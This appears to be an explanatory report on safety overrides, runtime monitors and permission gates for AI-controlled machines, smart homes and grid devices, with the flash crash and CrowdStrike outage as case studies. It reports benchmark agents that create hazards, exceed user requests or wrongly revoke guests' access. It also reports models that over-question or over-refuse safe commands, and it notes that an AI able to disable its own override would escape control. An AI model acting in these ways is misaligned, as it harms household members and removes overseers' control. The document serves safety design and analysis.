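One machine was an upright pendulum on a rotating arm, which falls over quickly if the controller makes a mistake. The monitor checked it every 2 milliseconds and calculated an index that was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup could certainly recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control only when the index had fallen below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. The monitor also checked whether the network's commands arrived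 on time. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4 available.

When somebody pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control of it and the backup recovered it. But the monitor judged only the pendulum's current state, and the researchers admit that one bad command could in theory carry the pendulum past the point of recovery between checks. They accepted the risk because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

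The other machine was a small wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its safety system measured distances with lidar every 100 milliseconds. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, the rover could travel 30 centimetres between measurements. As the rover neared an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second. If the rover got closer still, the backup stopped it until a person approved a restart.

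The researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the backup ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network could request. The backup reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover completed the course without an emergency stop. The researchers acknowledge that this attack was mild, but it showed that a backup can check tampered network output before it reaches the motors.

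The rover's wheels slid on the corridor floor, so the researchers set its speed limits by experiment, and those limits may not suit another surface. They also kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

### Protecting the override

An override can be dangerous if it acts on wrong information. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation fault that makes Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The F-16 therefore tests the systems that Auto GCAS relies on and blocks the manoeuvre if one of them has failed.

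Jackson and colleagues consider perception less reliable than control in cars, and faulty perception can give a switch wrong information just as it can a monitor. Giving the switch its own simple perception does not solve this. In a snowstorm, a crude lidar check will either brake for snowflakes or filter out so many reflections that it misses a real obstacle. A check that can tell snowflakes from obstacles is probably too complex to verify.

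Jackson and colleagues propose letting a car drive on only if its main software selects lidar readings that show a clear path ahead and submits them to a small monitor for checking. The lidar unit signs its readings digitally, so the main software cannot invent them. Checking such evidence is much easier than finding it, and the researchers formally verified the lidar checker. The sensor still has to work properly, and the readings can rule out only obstacles above a certain size.

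The override should also work without a network link. Waymo's typical delay from its overseas centres is 250 milliseconds each way. At 20 metres per second, a car that had to send its data there and wait for a stop command would travel 10 metres before the command arrived, even if somebody answered instantly. The link may also fail in the emergency that creates the danger, as when the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile networks. A distant operator can still have a button that requests a stop, but the car must be able to brake without that request.

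Keeping the override local also makes it harder to attack. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, only the half of the chip running the neural network had internet access. The safety half was on the same chip, so a hardware failure could still disable both. Engineers can guard against this with separate hardware, or with brakes that engage automatically when the signal disappears.

Deciding who can disable the override needs the same care. A trained F-16 pilot can turn Auto GCAS off, which helped pilots to trust it. If an AI controller could turn off its own override, the override would no longer constrain it. The people who run the system can also remove the protection. Uber did this before the Tempe crash by disconnecting Volvo's automatic braking during automated driving.

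### The cost of caution

Every safety margin reduces what the machine can do. Suppose a car's sensors detect 35.3 metres of clear road ahead. An override set for good grip lets the car travel at up to 20 metres per second, but one set for half as much grip lowers the limit to 14.3 metres per second. On a dry day, the lower limit would make the car almost 30% slower than necessary, and other drivers might overtake it in dangerous places.

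A car that measured its grip on the road as it drove could use smaller margins, but its safety would then depend on that measurement. Auto GCAS avoids much of the problem by waiting until the last moment at which its manoeuvre still works, so it rarely interferes with normal flying. A robotaxi cannot wait that long if it carries standing passengers or has a lorry close behind.

Runtime assurance also adds parts that can fail, more software to test and new targets for attackers. Nesti and colleagues needed specialist knowledge to divide the chip, and had to give the rover's safety functions two processor cores. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller could do the whole job, because engineers can test that controller thoroughly and use it alone.

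### When stopping is dangerous

A backup has to bring the machine to a state where it can safely stay. For the rover in the corridor, that means stopping. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing place, and that fast fixed-wing aircraft, which would fall if they stopped, could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. The aircraft can circle only until their fuel runs out.

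A car is safe at a standstill only if it stops in the right place. Emergency braking to protect a pedestrian can endanger the people behind. Suppose another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed, 20 metres per second, and its driver takes 0.87 seconds to brake, the average for an obvious red stop sign. That car travels 17 metres before it starts to slow down, so it hits the car in front even if its brakes are just as good. Stopping in a traffic lane can also block an ambulance, as robotaxis did in San Francisco. Mehmood and colleagues therefore give an example of a safe plan in which the car steers to the side of the road before stopping.

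Backups can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with one backup that keeps it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it out of a forbidden area. If both dangers arise together, the system may avoid the ground first and enter the forbidden area as a result. A combined design could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it is more expensive to develop and verify.

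Where stopping is dangerous, the backup has to keep the machine working in a simpler way. The 777's secondary controller, for example, keeps flying the aircraft. In a house, turning off a faulty heat pump prevents overheating, but in a cold week it could harm a frail resident within hours. A plain thermostat would be a better backup because it would keep the house warm until somebody repaired the AI system, though it would waste some energy by ignoring electricity prices and weather forecasts.

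## What changes when language models direct homes and robots?

A collision override can ignore who gave a command, because driving into a pedestrian is wrong whoever ordered it. Turning the bolt on a front door is harmless in itself, but whether the door should open depends heavily on whether the request came from the owner or from a child with a stranger on the doorstep. This was less of a problem when household devices obeyed a key, a switch or a few set phrases. Many now take open-ended requests through a foundation model, which is a large model, such as a language model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

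### From a request to an actuator

Amazon (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of customers use the new version of its Alexa voice assistant and ask it to do more complex things than before. Its latest Echo Dot speaker has a built-in hub that connects to lights, locks and thermostats. Google is replacing its older home assistant with its Gemini model. In *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home*, Alexander (2026) announced keyless entry and smarter audio alerts in November. In *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, Keverenge (2026) reports that Google also improved the handling of complex commands that month, and that even simple jobs such as turning off the bedroom lights had repeatedly caused problems.

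Suppose somebody says "it's too cold in my room". The example comes from Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSmartHome*, a test of home assistants that can hear and see. A typical assistant would handle it like this:

1. A microphone records the request, and the model receives it along with access to information about the home's devices.
2. The model works out what the person wants. Here it has to identify the speaker, find out which room is theirs and infer that they want more heat.
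3. It plans the steps, such as reading the room's temperature and then raising the heater's target to 21°C.
4. It calls a tool, which means that it writes a short structured message naming a device, an action and a value. Ordinary software passes the message to the heater.
5. The heater's actuator opens a valve or closes a switch. The model checks the new state, then continues with the plan or reports that it has finished.

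Assistants can also schedule actions for later, so a request made at noon may open a valve at midnight, when nobody is paying attention. *SMH-Bench* (2026) adds memory, personal preferences and household constraints to what such an agent must coordinate.

A robot can work in much the same way, with tools such as "pick up" and "open" instead of heater settings. Some robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there may be no written plan to inspect. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes a shift from robots that repeat fixed industrial tasks to robots that plan in unfamiliar rooms, and says that safety monitoring for complex households is underdeveloped.

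The choice of tools limits what a model can do. Home Assistant, a popular open-source program for running a smart home, has an interface that lets a language model send only set types of request to devices the owner has exposed to it, and doesn't let the model carry out administrative tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, found this interface too narrow for their experiments with agents meant to repair failed automations, so they used a broader one that also manages devices and automations.

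### A safe command can still be wrong

Physical limits are still necessary, especially for robots, because a limit on force or speed reduces the danger of a robot causing harm, whatever the language model has planned. Yang and colleagues cite a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. They also cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

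Fixed limits also catch some bad household commands. In *SafeToolBench* (2025), a test of whether models recognise risky requests before acting on them, models made more errors in the home than in any other domain, including finance and healthcare. One agent did not recognise the risk in setting an air conditioner to 0 degrees for the next morning. A thermostat with a minimum setting would have rejected that command without needing any information about the person who gave it.

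Whether a door should be unlocked depends on authority, meaning whether this person may give the command, and on intent, meaning whether the action is what the person wanted. A limit on the lock's motor cannot ensure either. *SafeMCP* (2026) includes an example in which the user wants all invited guests to have access to a smart lock, but the agent revokes access for several people named Sarah based only on their name. The lock works correctly and the user has the authority to manage it, but some invited guests can no longer get in.

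Similarly, a robot arm that moves gently and accurately can still endanger someone, for example by handing a bottle of medicine to a toddler. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with people on various tasks, therefore scores authorisation separately from the safety of each action. Its list of unsafe acts includes changing something important without approval, doing something irreversible without a warning, and going beyond what the user asked for.

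### A gate between the plan and the lock

Developers can put a gate between the model's plan and the actuators. The gate is ordinary software that checks who requested each proposed command, whether that person has permission, and whether the command is acceptable given the current state of the home. It then allows the command, refuses it or asks a person to decide.

Take a freezing evening in January. The owner is on her way home, a weekend guest is out for a walk, and the owner's nine-year-old son and frail father are in the house. She has set these rules:

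- She may control everything.
- Her son may control lights and music.
- The guest may unlock the front door until 11 p.m. and adjust the heating in the guest room.
- In freezing weather, nobody may turn the heating off completely while someone is at home, unless an adult in the house agrees.

| Who asks | "Unlock the front door" | "Turn off the heating" |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, by phone | **Allow.** She has permission, and her phone is at the door | **Ask.** She has permission, but her father is at home. The gate offers 17°C instead, or asks him |
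| Her son, by voice | **Refuse** and alert the owner. He has no permission, and the doorbell camera shows someone outside | **Refuse.** He has no permission, but the gate can tell his mother that he is too warm |
| The guest, with a temporary key on his phone | **Allow** at 9 p.m. **Ask** the owner if it is 2 a.m. | **Refuse** for the whole house, and offer to turn down the guest room |

The bolt would move the same way for all three people. The gate also needs a default for unanswered questions, which here should be to keep the door locked and the heating on. The door must still open by hand from the inside, so that a refusal cannot trap anyone in a fire.

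When a request is spoken, the weakest step is identifying who made it. In tests by Jung and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right device 95% of the time when the speaker named it, but only 72% of the time when the answer depended on who was speaking, as with "the AC in my room". People scored 98% and 92%. Four other models often failed because they never looked up whose room was whose. The tests didn't cover permissions, but an assistant that confuses two people's bedrooms could also confuse what each person is allowed to do. For locks, a phone key or a code is better evidence of identity than a voice, although a phone key shows only that the phone is there, not who is holding it.

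Content from outside the household can also mislead an agent about what its user wants. The gate therefore needs a record of where each instruction came from. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of agents that respond to sound, points out that this record must be kept through each conversion, for example from speech to text. If the gate receives only the words "unlock the door", it cannot determine whether they came from the owner or the television.

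*Say What You Mean* (2025) presents a system that lets a homeowner describe in plain language who may do what. It turns the description into formal policies and checks guests' requests against them. Describing the rules this way is much easier than filling in forms for every device, but a mistranslated rule would let the wrong person in every time. The owner should therefore see what a rule would allow before it takes effect.

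### Whose home is it?

The person who sets up the system usually writes the rules, and other people in the home may never have agreed to them. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in Britain, found that men often managed a household's devices and permissions, while women were more often "passenger users" whose data the devices collected. Other participants described homes that relied on trust and explicit consent.

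A gate that always obeys the account holder would strengthen that person's control over everyone else. A man could turn off the heating from another city while his partner was at home, and the gate would allow it because his account has full permission. This is why the heating rule in the example applies to the owner too. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), a study of shared accounts, cites earlier research that suggests access controls based on location and notices that tell users about activity. Such notices would at least let the partner see who had changed the heating. Recognising people by voice or face raises another question of consent, because the system may have to store a guest's voice to recognise it.

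### How often do agents act unsafely?

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an early test of eight agents on 750 tasks. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of openly hazardous instructions, such as to put bread on a stove and turn the stove on. More recent tests also include hazards that the instruction does not mention.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in simulated homes described in text. Each home contained about 12 potential hazards, such as a metal spoon already inside the microwave, and every task could be done safely. Given only examples of ordinary plans, Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of the tasks, but 63% of its plans caused at least one hazard. It completed only 36% of the tasks safely.

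The researchers then gave the models examples of safe plans and written guidelines, and had each model check and revise its own plan. Gemini's share of hazardous plans fell to 15%, and it still completed 90% of the tasks. GPT-5 mini's share of hazardous plans fell from 70% to 30%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 83% to 61%. Adding the self-check reduced the share of tasks GPT-5 mini completed safely from 53%, with the examples and guidelines alone, to 48%.

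These rates count a cupboard left open as a hazard, so they overstate the danger to people. But the models received a perfect description of each room, which a real robot would not have. Both models are older than the best ones available in late 2026. The gap between recognising a hazard and avoiding it may be the more lasting result. When the researchers showed Gemini single actions, it identified 99% of the unsafe ones, though it also labelled 23% of the safe ones as unsafe. It still overlooked hazards when it had to plan a long task.

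Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, tested a gate called SafeGate on 230 robot commands. A language model lists the hazards in a command and any important missing information, such as the age of the person the robot is serving. Software matches each hazard to safety conditions in a library written by people. Using fixed rules, SafeGate then rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, asks a person if important information is missing or the library doesn't cover a hazard, and otherwise authorises the command.

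The researchers compared SafeGate with two language models working alone and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard. These earlier systems check commands against constraints but cannot ask questions.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands that led to a question | Ambiguous commands that led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
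| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | – | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | – | – |

SafeGate kept most of the robot's usefulness and accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands. That result is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%, and the researchers wrote the benchmark themselves. When a command was ambiguous, the right response was to ask, but SafeGate did so only 28% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone (last column). SafeGate did ask fewer needless questions.

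### Why constant confirmation fails

If an assistant asks a person to confirm many safe commands, only a small share of its questions will concern dangerous ones. Suppose a household gives 40 commands a day, or 280 a week, and one of the 280 is dangerous. If the assistant questions 48% of the safe commands, as GPT-4o did, the family gets about 134 needless questions a week. At SafeGate's rate of 4.8%, it gets about 13. If the assistant also asks about the dangerous command, that question is one of about 135 in the first case and one of about 14 in the second.

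After answering "yes" a hundred times, people stop reading the question, which is automation bias again. If the family reads only one question in ten, constant confirmation stops a tenth of the dangerous commands and interrupts the family about 19 times a day. Rates in a home would differ, since SafeGate's benchmark contains far more unsafe and ambiguous commands than a normal week does. But the questions become less useful whenever nearly all of them have the same answer.

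A system can also ask the wrong person for confirmation. Asking the child "Are you sure you want to unlock the door?" confirms his intent without establishing whether he is allowed to unlock it. Only an adult with permission can approve that, and the adult needs to know who is outside.

The assistant should save questions for actions that are hard to undo and cases where the answer could change the decision. It can turn off a lamp without asking, because anyone can turn it back on. When it asks about a door, "Your son wants to let in someone I don't recognise" is much more useful than "Allow this action?" Standing permissions, such as the guest's 11 p.m. limit in the example, make other questions unnecessary.

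Offering a safe alternative can also help. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 models as general agents, not specifically in homes. The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where they had a safe way to do what the user wanted, but in 27% to 40% of cases where they had none. If a model tries to switch off the heating, a gate that offers 17°C instead gives it a safe way to help. Models are less reliable when no safe option exists, so the gate, rather than the model, should refuse in those cases.

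### Should the model hold the authority?

Zheng and colleagues propose a general version of this arrangement for vehicles, drones and robots. Foundation models interpret scenes, draft plans and suggest rules, but they do not directly control the machine. Authority stays with components that engineers can check independently, including a runtime monitor and a verified backup controller, arranged as in the Simplex architecture. The researchers describe this as separating capability from authority, since even a very capable model does not need final control over an actuator.

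For this to work, the model has to describe the situation in a form that other software can check. Zheng and colleagues want an explicit record of objects, people and their relationships, with the source and uncertainty of each entry. In a home, the record might say that the father is upstairs, based on a motion sensor reading from ten minutes ago. The gate can apply a rule to that entry, but not to the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

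When a language model writes the rules for a home, it turns an instruction such as "guests can let themselves in during the day" into a formal rule. A separate program checks the rule, and the model revises it if the check fails. The program can find contradictions, but it cannot determine whether the owner counts 10 p.m. as daytime. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that a formal rule can be valid and still misrepresent what people meant.

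Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment, but SafeGate offers some evidence for the idea. It used GPT-4o to analyse commands and left the final decision to fixed rules. GPT-4o alone accepted 52% of the safe commands, compared with 93% for SafeGate, and neither accepted an unsafe one. This division seems to have made the robot more useful without making it less safe. SafeGate still depends on the model to list the hazards. If the model overlooks one, the fixed rules authorise the command because they have nothing to reject.

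Direct control by the model needs less engineering and can cope with situations that nobody wrote a rule for. A robot folding laundry makes thousands of small adjustments that would be hard to describe as a list of objects and relationships, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions can lose information. Restricting the model also has drawbacks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found that Home Assistant's narrower interface ruled out the repairs they wanted their agents to make. But an agent with enough access to repair an automation may also be able to break it. The agent could instead draft the repair and let the owner approve it once, which is a far better use of confirmation than asking the owner about every lamp.

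Direct control also makes safety depend on the model being right every time, including after each update. A separate gate, like other runtime assurance, can stay in place when the model changes, provided that the new model still meets the gate's assumptions. The case for a separate gate is strong for locks and heating, because the important rules are few and a family can understand them. It is weaker for a robot tidying a kitchen, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Checked components can limit the robot's force, keep it away from the stove and stop it when a person comes too close, but the model will still make much of the remaining judgement.

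Even in the simple cases, the gate can act on a false record. If the motion sensor misses the father because he is asleep, the record shows an empty house and the gate lets the owner turn off the heating. A thermostat that never lets the house fall below 16°C would protect him even when the sensor misses him.

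## What happens when many automated systems act together?

A thermostat that never lets a house fall below 16°C protects the people inside. But if a hundred thousand houses have the same thermostat, a cold night may start all their heat pumps within a few minutes and cause a power cut that leaves every house without heating.

The heat pumps cause trouble because they respond in the same way to the same conditions. Systems can also respond to each other. If one trading program's sales lower a price, and the lower price makes another program sell, the price falls further, which can trigger more selling.

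Automated systems that share a model, a supplier or an update can make the same mistakes. If a thousand robots run the same model and meet the same unfamiliar warning sign, they may all misread it, whereas robots that make independent mistakes rarely fail together.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide the best-documented case of programs reacting to each other at machine speed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5% to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official findings are in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly by staff of the futures regulator (the CFTC) and the shares regulator (the SEC). The blog Can Turtles Fly reprints the report's summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

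The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were nervous about European debt, and the value of buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had dropped by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

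High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell quickly and hold few contracts for long, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so they began to sell once they had about 3,300. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

To illustrate the flaw, suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, making the program's sales target for the next minute 900. If high-frequency traders then trade contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the target rises to 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

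| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts, the fund's program speeds up, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m. | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
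| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 p.m. | The fund's program stops selling, with prices rising rapidly |

The fund's program followed its instructions, and the high-frequency traders kept their holdings within the usual range. A monitor that checked each program against its own limits would probably have raised no alarm. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

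### How a pause helped, and how pauses hurt

The five-second pause came from a safeguard called Stop Logic at CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market. Donohue (2010), in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*, told regulators that the exchange stopped matching orders but kept accepting new ones. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, including 6 points in the last 5 milliseconds, which was too fast for a person to step in. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price then rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

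Donohue was CME's chief executive and had good reason to praise its software, but the regulators gave the same account of the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after a big news event.

Pauses elsewhere made things worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, because the prices might have come from faulty data. But so many firms stopped trading or cut back that some shares had almost no buyers left. Sell orders then matched with placeholder offers to buy that nobody had expected to use. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less.

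The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in certain shares, but Donohue believed that sellers' orders moved to other exchanges that had no such rule. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent nearly two minutes after the New York exchange intervened. CME's pause worked because it stopped everyone in that market at once.

### Today's circuit breakers

Market-wide circuit breakers halt all share trading after a large fall. In 2010 they were set at 10%, 20% and 30%. According to Donohue, they were not triggered on 6 May because the fall stopped just short of 10%, at a time of day when trading would have halted only after a fall of at least 20%.

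The SEC's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* lists the current triggers as falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. Either of the first two halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m., and the third ends trading for the day. Under another rule, trades in an individual stock have to stay within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The rule applies across exchanges, so sellers can't avoid it by sending their orders elsewhere.

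The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. The group consisted of exchanges, the industry's own regulator and advisers from large financial firms, so this was not an outside assessment. The halts did not stop prices from falling. On 16 March the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, and it closed 12% down.

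The outcome in 2020 probably differed from 2010 because the cause was different. A pause can break a loop between programs, but investors in 2020 were selling because of real news, and a pause only gave them time to think about it.

An exchange can pause trading with little harm. Orders wait in a computer, and exchanges can cancel bad trades afterwards, as they did with the 20,000 from 6 May. But a car at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in five seconds. If its software is frozen, the car keeps moving, and if it brakes, it may block the road, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout. A power grid cannot pause either, because generation has to match consumption at every moment. Designers of physical systems therefore have more reason to prevent machines from acting the same way at the same time.

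### A million car chargers

Suppose a million electric cars are plugged in overnight, each on a 7-kilowatt charger set to start when a cheap tariff begins at midnight:

1,000,000 × 7 kW = 7 GW

South Australia's average demand, for comparison, is 1.5 gigawatts. If each charger instead waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, the same load arrives gradually:

7 GW ÷ 10 minutes = 0.7 GW a minute

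That is about 1,667 chargers, or 12 megawatts, every second. Because each charger picks its own delay, the number typically varies by only about 40 either way. The random delay makes the chargers' start times independent again, after the shared tariff had linked them. It delays charging by five minutes on average, which hardly matters for a car parked until morning.

Britain requires this delay by law. Under regulation 11 of the UK government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a charge point must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The owner can cancel a delay. The delay doesn't apply when the charger is providing a response service to the grid, since it could defeat the purpose of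 a quick response.

The UK government plans to replace regulation 11, which was still unamended in the official text in August 2026. Its consultation document, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), explains that some companies had read the right to cancel a delay as permission to switch delays off for good. If the owners of 300,000 of the million chargers switched off their delays, 2.1 gigawatts of demand would still arrive at once.

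The UK government's *Consultation draft energy smart appliances regulations 2026* would let a user cancel the delay for one use only. It would also extend the duty to heat pumps, other electric heating and home batteries from 31 December 2027. Officials were also worried about appliances acting together after a large power or communications failure. They proposed only non-binding guidance on this at first, and legal requirements later.

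Random delays are less effective when one company directly controls many devices, because its command may make them all respond at once. In August 2026, the UK government said in a later decision under its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* that firms controlling household devices for the electricity system would need a licence from March 2028.

### Limits that follow the network

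Making each car charger wait a random time before it starts slows the rise in demand but does not lower the peak. If a million chargers start at random times over ten minutes, they still draw 7 gigawatts once all of them are running. If the cables cannot carry that load, somebody has to limit how much power the chargers draw.

Australia has the reverse problem, with too much solar power flowing out of homes. In South Australia, 45% of homes have rooftop panels, and rooftop solar once met 113% of the state's demand, according to SA Power Networks (2025), the company that runs the local network. Heavy exports can overload part of the network and raise its voltage (InDaily, *South Australian trial attracts national attention*, 2022). Inverters, which convert the panels' output for household use, then switch off.

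The traditional remedy is a fixed export limit, low enough to be safe in the worst hour of the year. An operating envelope replaces it with a limit that the network operator updates as conditions change. The device may operate freely within that limit.

To calculate the limit, the operator estimates how much power the local equipment can take and how much nearby homes will use. Imagine a street where the transformer can accept 60 kilowatts flowing back from the homes. Twenty homes have solar and twenty do not. Ignoring voltage, the limit for each solar home is:

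(60 kW + what the other homes use) ÷ 20

On a mild spring day, when the other homes use 1 kilowatt each, each solar home is allowed to export up to 4 kilowatts. On a hot afternoon, when the other homes run air conditioners and use 4 kilowatts each, the limit rises to 7 kilowatts. A fixed limit would have to stay at 4 kilowatts or less all year.

The operator's server sends the limits over the internet in a common format called CSIP-AUS. According to SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report*, the format supports similar schemes in South Australia, Victoria and Queensland. Suppose a home's panels produce 8 kilowatts, the household uses 2 and the export limit is 4. The system can store the other 2 kilowatts in a battery, or the inverter can reduce its output, and the operator doesn't need to know which.

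If the connection fails, the last export limit may soon be out of date, so the inverter needs a low default. A plausible default is 1.5 kilowatts. PV Tech's *SolarEdge becomes first vendor to meet South Australia’s Dynamic Export regulations* reported that this is the fixed limit for new sites that do not comply with the state's rules for adjustable exports.

This protects the local cables but can create a new synchronised response. If 100,000 homes are each exporting 6 kilowatts when a shared server fails, and they all fall back to 1.5 kilowatts, the grid loses 450 megawatts, nearly a third of the state's average demand. Spreading the fallback over several minutes would make the drop more gradual, provided the local cables could carry the higher exports for that long.

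### Results and objections

SA Power Networks ran the trial from September 2021 to March 2023 with another network company and several equipment makers. It told participants to expect a 10-kilowatt export limit 98% of the time, according to *SAPN response to AER consultation on Flexible Export Limits*. IEEFA's *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* (2024) cites modelling by the company with the same result, and notes that 10 kilowatts is double the earlier limit. These are forecasts rather than measurements of what customers got. The remaining 2% is about 175 hours a year, likely sunny ones when panels have the most power to export. The loss may still be small, since wholesale prices at such times are often low or negative.

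By 2025 the scheme was open to new and upgrading solar customers across the state (SA Power Networks, *Powering ahead*, 2025). Electricity retailers have also begun to limit solar output. SA Power Networks' *MAS Trial Report* (2026) describes offers that pay customers to have their output cut when wholesale prices are negative. The retailer's control system then has to work alongside the network's limit on the same inverter, and when the local network is congested, the inverter has to follow the stricter of the two limits.

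Operating envelopes deal with congestion on local cables. When solar output threatens the whole state's grid, South Australia's inverter standards allow rooftop systems to be "switched off" on the instruction of AEMO, the national market operator. RenewEconomy reported that this had already happened at least once and that the state wanted similar powers over car chargers, pool pumps, water heaters and air conditioners.

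One objection is about fairness. An equal limit for every home is easy to understand, but homes at the end of a long line raise the voltage more, so a network can often carry more solar in total if it restricts those homes most, even though their owners paid as much for their panels as anyone else. The scheme also applies only to new and upgrading customers, so their limits vary while owners of older systems keep fixed ones.

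Critics can also object that the arrangement gives the operator too much power. A network company that can lower export limits has less reason to pay for thicker cables, and a customer cannot easily check whether a low limit was necessary. SA Power Networks accepts that the scheme needs public consent and planned a website where customers could see their current and past limits. The website would show how often the company restricts a home, but not whether it could have avoided the restrictions. An emergency switch is also dangerous if someone sends the wrong command or an attacker gains access, because one command reaches a very large number of rooftop solar systems. But a grid with more rooftop solar than demand would be hard to run without one, so the argument is mostly about who may use the switch and who checks its use afterwards.

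### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers running its protection software. More than 8 million of them crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The computers belonged to organisations that had little in common except a supplier. In Britain, a records system used by more than half of GP surgeries failed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

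One program checked the new file assuming it would have 21 inputs to work with, but the program that used the file on each computer received only 20. When that program tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike also had no specific test for this case, according to its report, as quoted by TechTarget.

The file had passed its check, and every computer had the same flaw, so having millions of copies gave no protection. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected type of software was back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The affected machines were mostly office computers and servers. A similar fault in software that controls heating or vehicles could cause physical damage in much less than ten days.

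### Keeping a fault from spreading

CrowdStrike has since added more tests and deployment stages, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small "canary" group and checks for problems before sending it to more computers. If the canary group had been 0.1% of the 8 million computers, a fault this obvious would have crashed about 8,000 of them.

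Staging an update delays it for most machines, by three days if it goes first to groups of 0.1%, 1% and 10% with a day's wait after each. That delay can matter a great deal for a security product that responds to new attacks, or a car with a known braking fault.

A canary group also reveals only the faults that occur under its conditions. A heat pump update could pass every stage in September and fail everywhere at the first frost. Companies can reduce this risk by choosing machines in different climates and by testing rare conditions separately. CrowdStrike also promised customers more control over when they receive updates. A hospital can use that control to wait until others have updated, but not every customer can wait.

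Automatic rollback limits the damage once a bad update has arrived. The device keeps its last working version and returns to it if the new one fails. This would have helped in July 2024, when computers that crashed every time they started could not easily download a correction. Rollback requires extra storage, and engineers have to make sure the old version still works with everything around it. It may also reopen a security hole that the update had closed. A car should roll back only when parked. Rollback depends on the device detecting that something is wrong. A heat pump that heats the house properly but starts at the same second as every other heat pump would pass its own checks, so it would not roll back.

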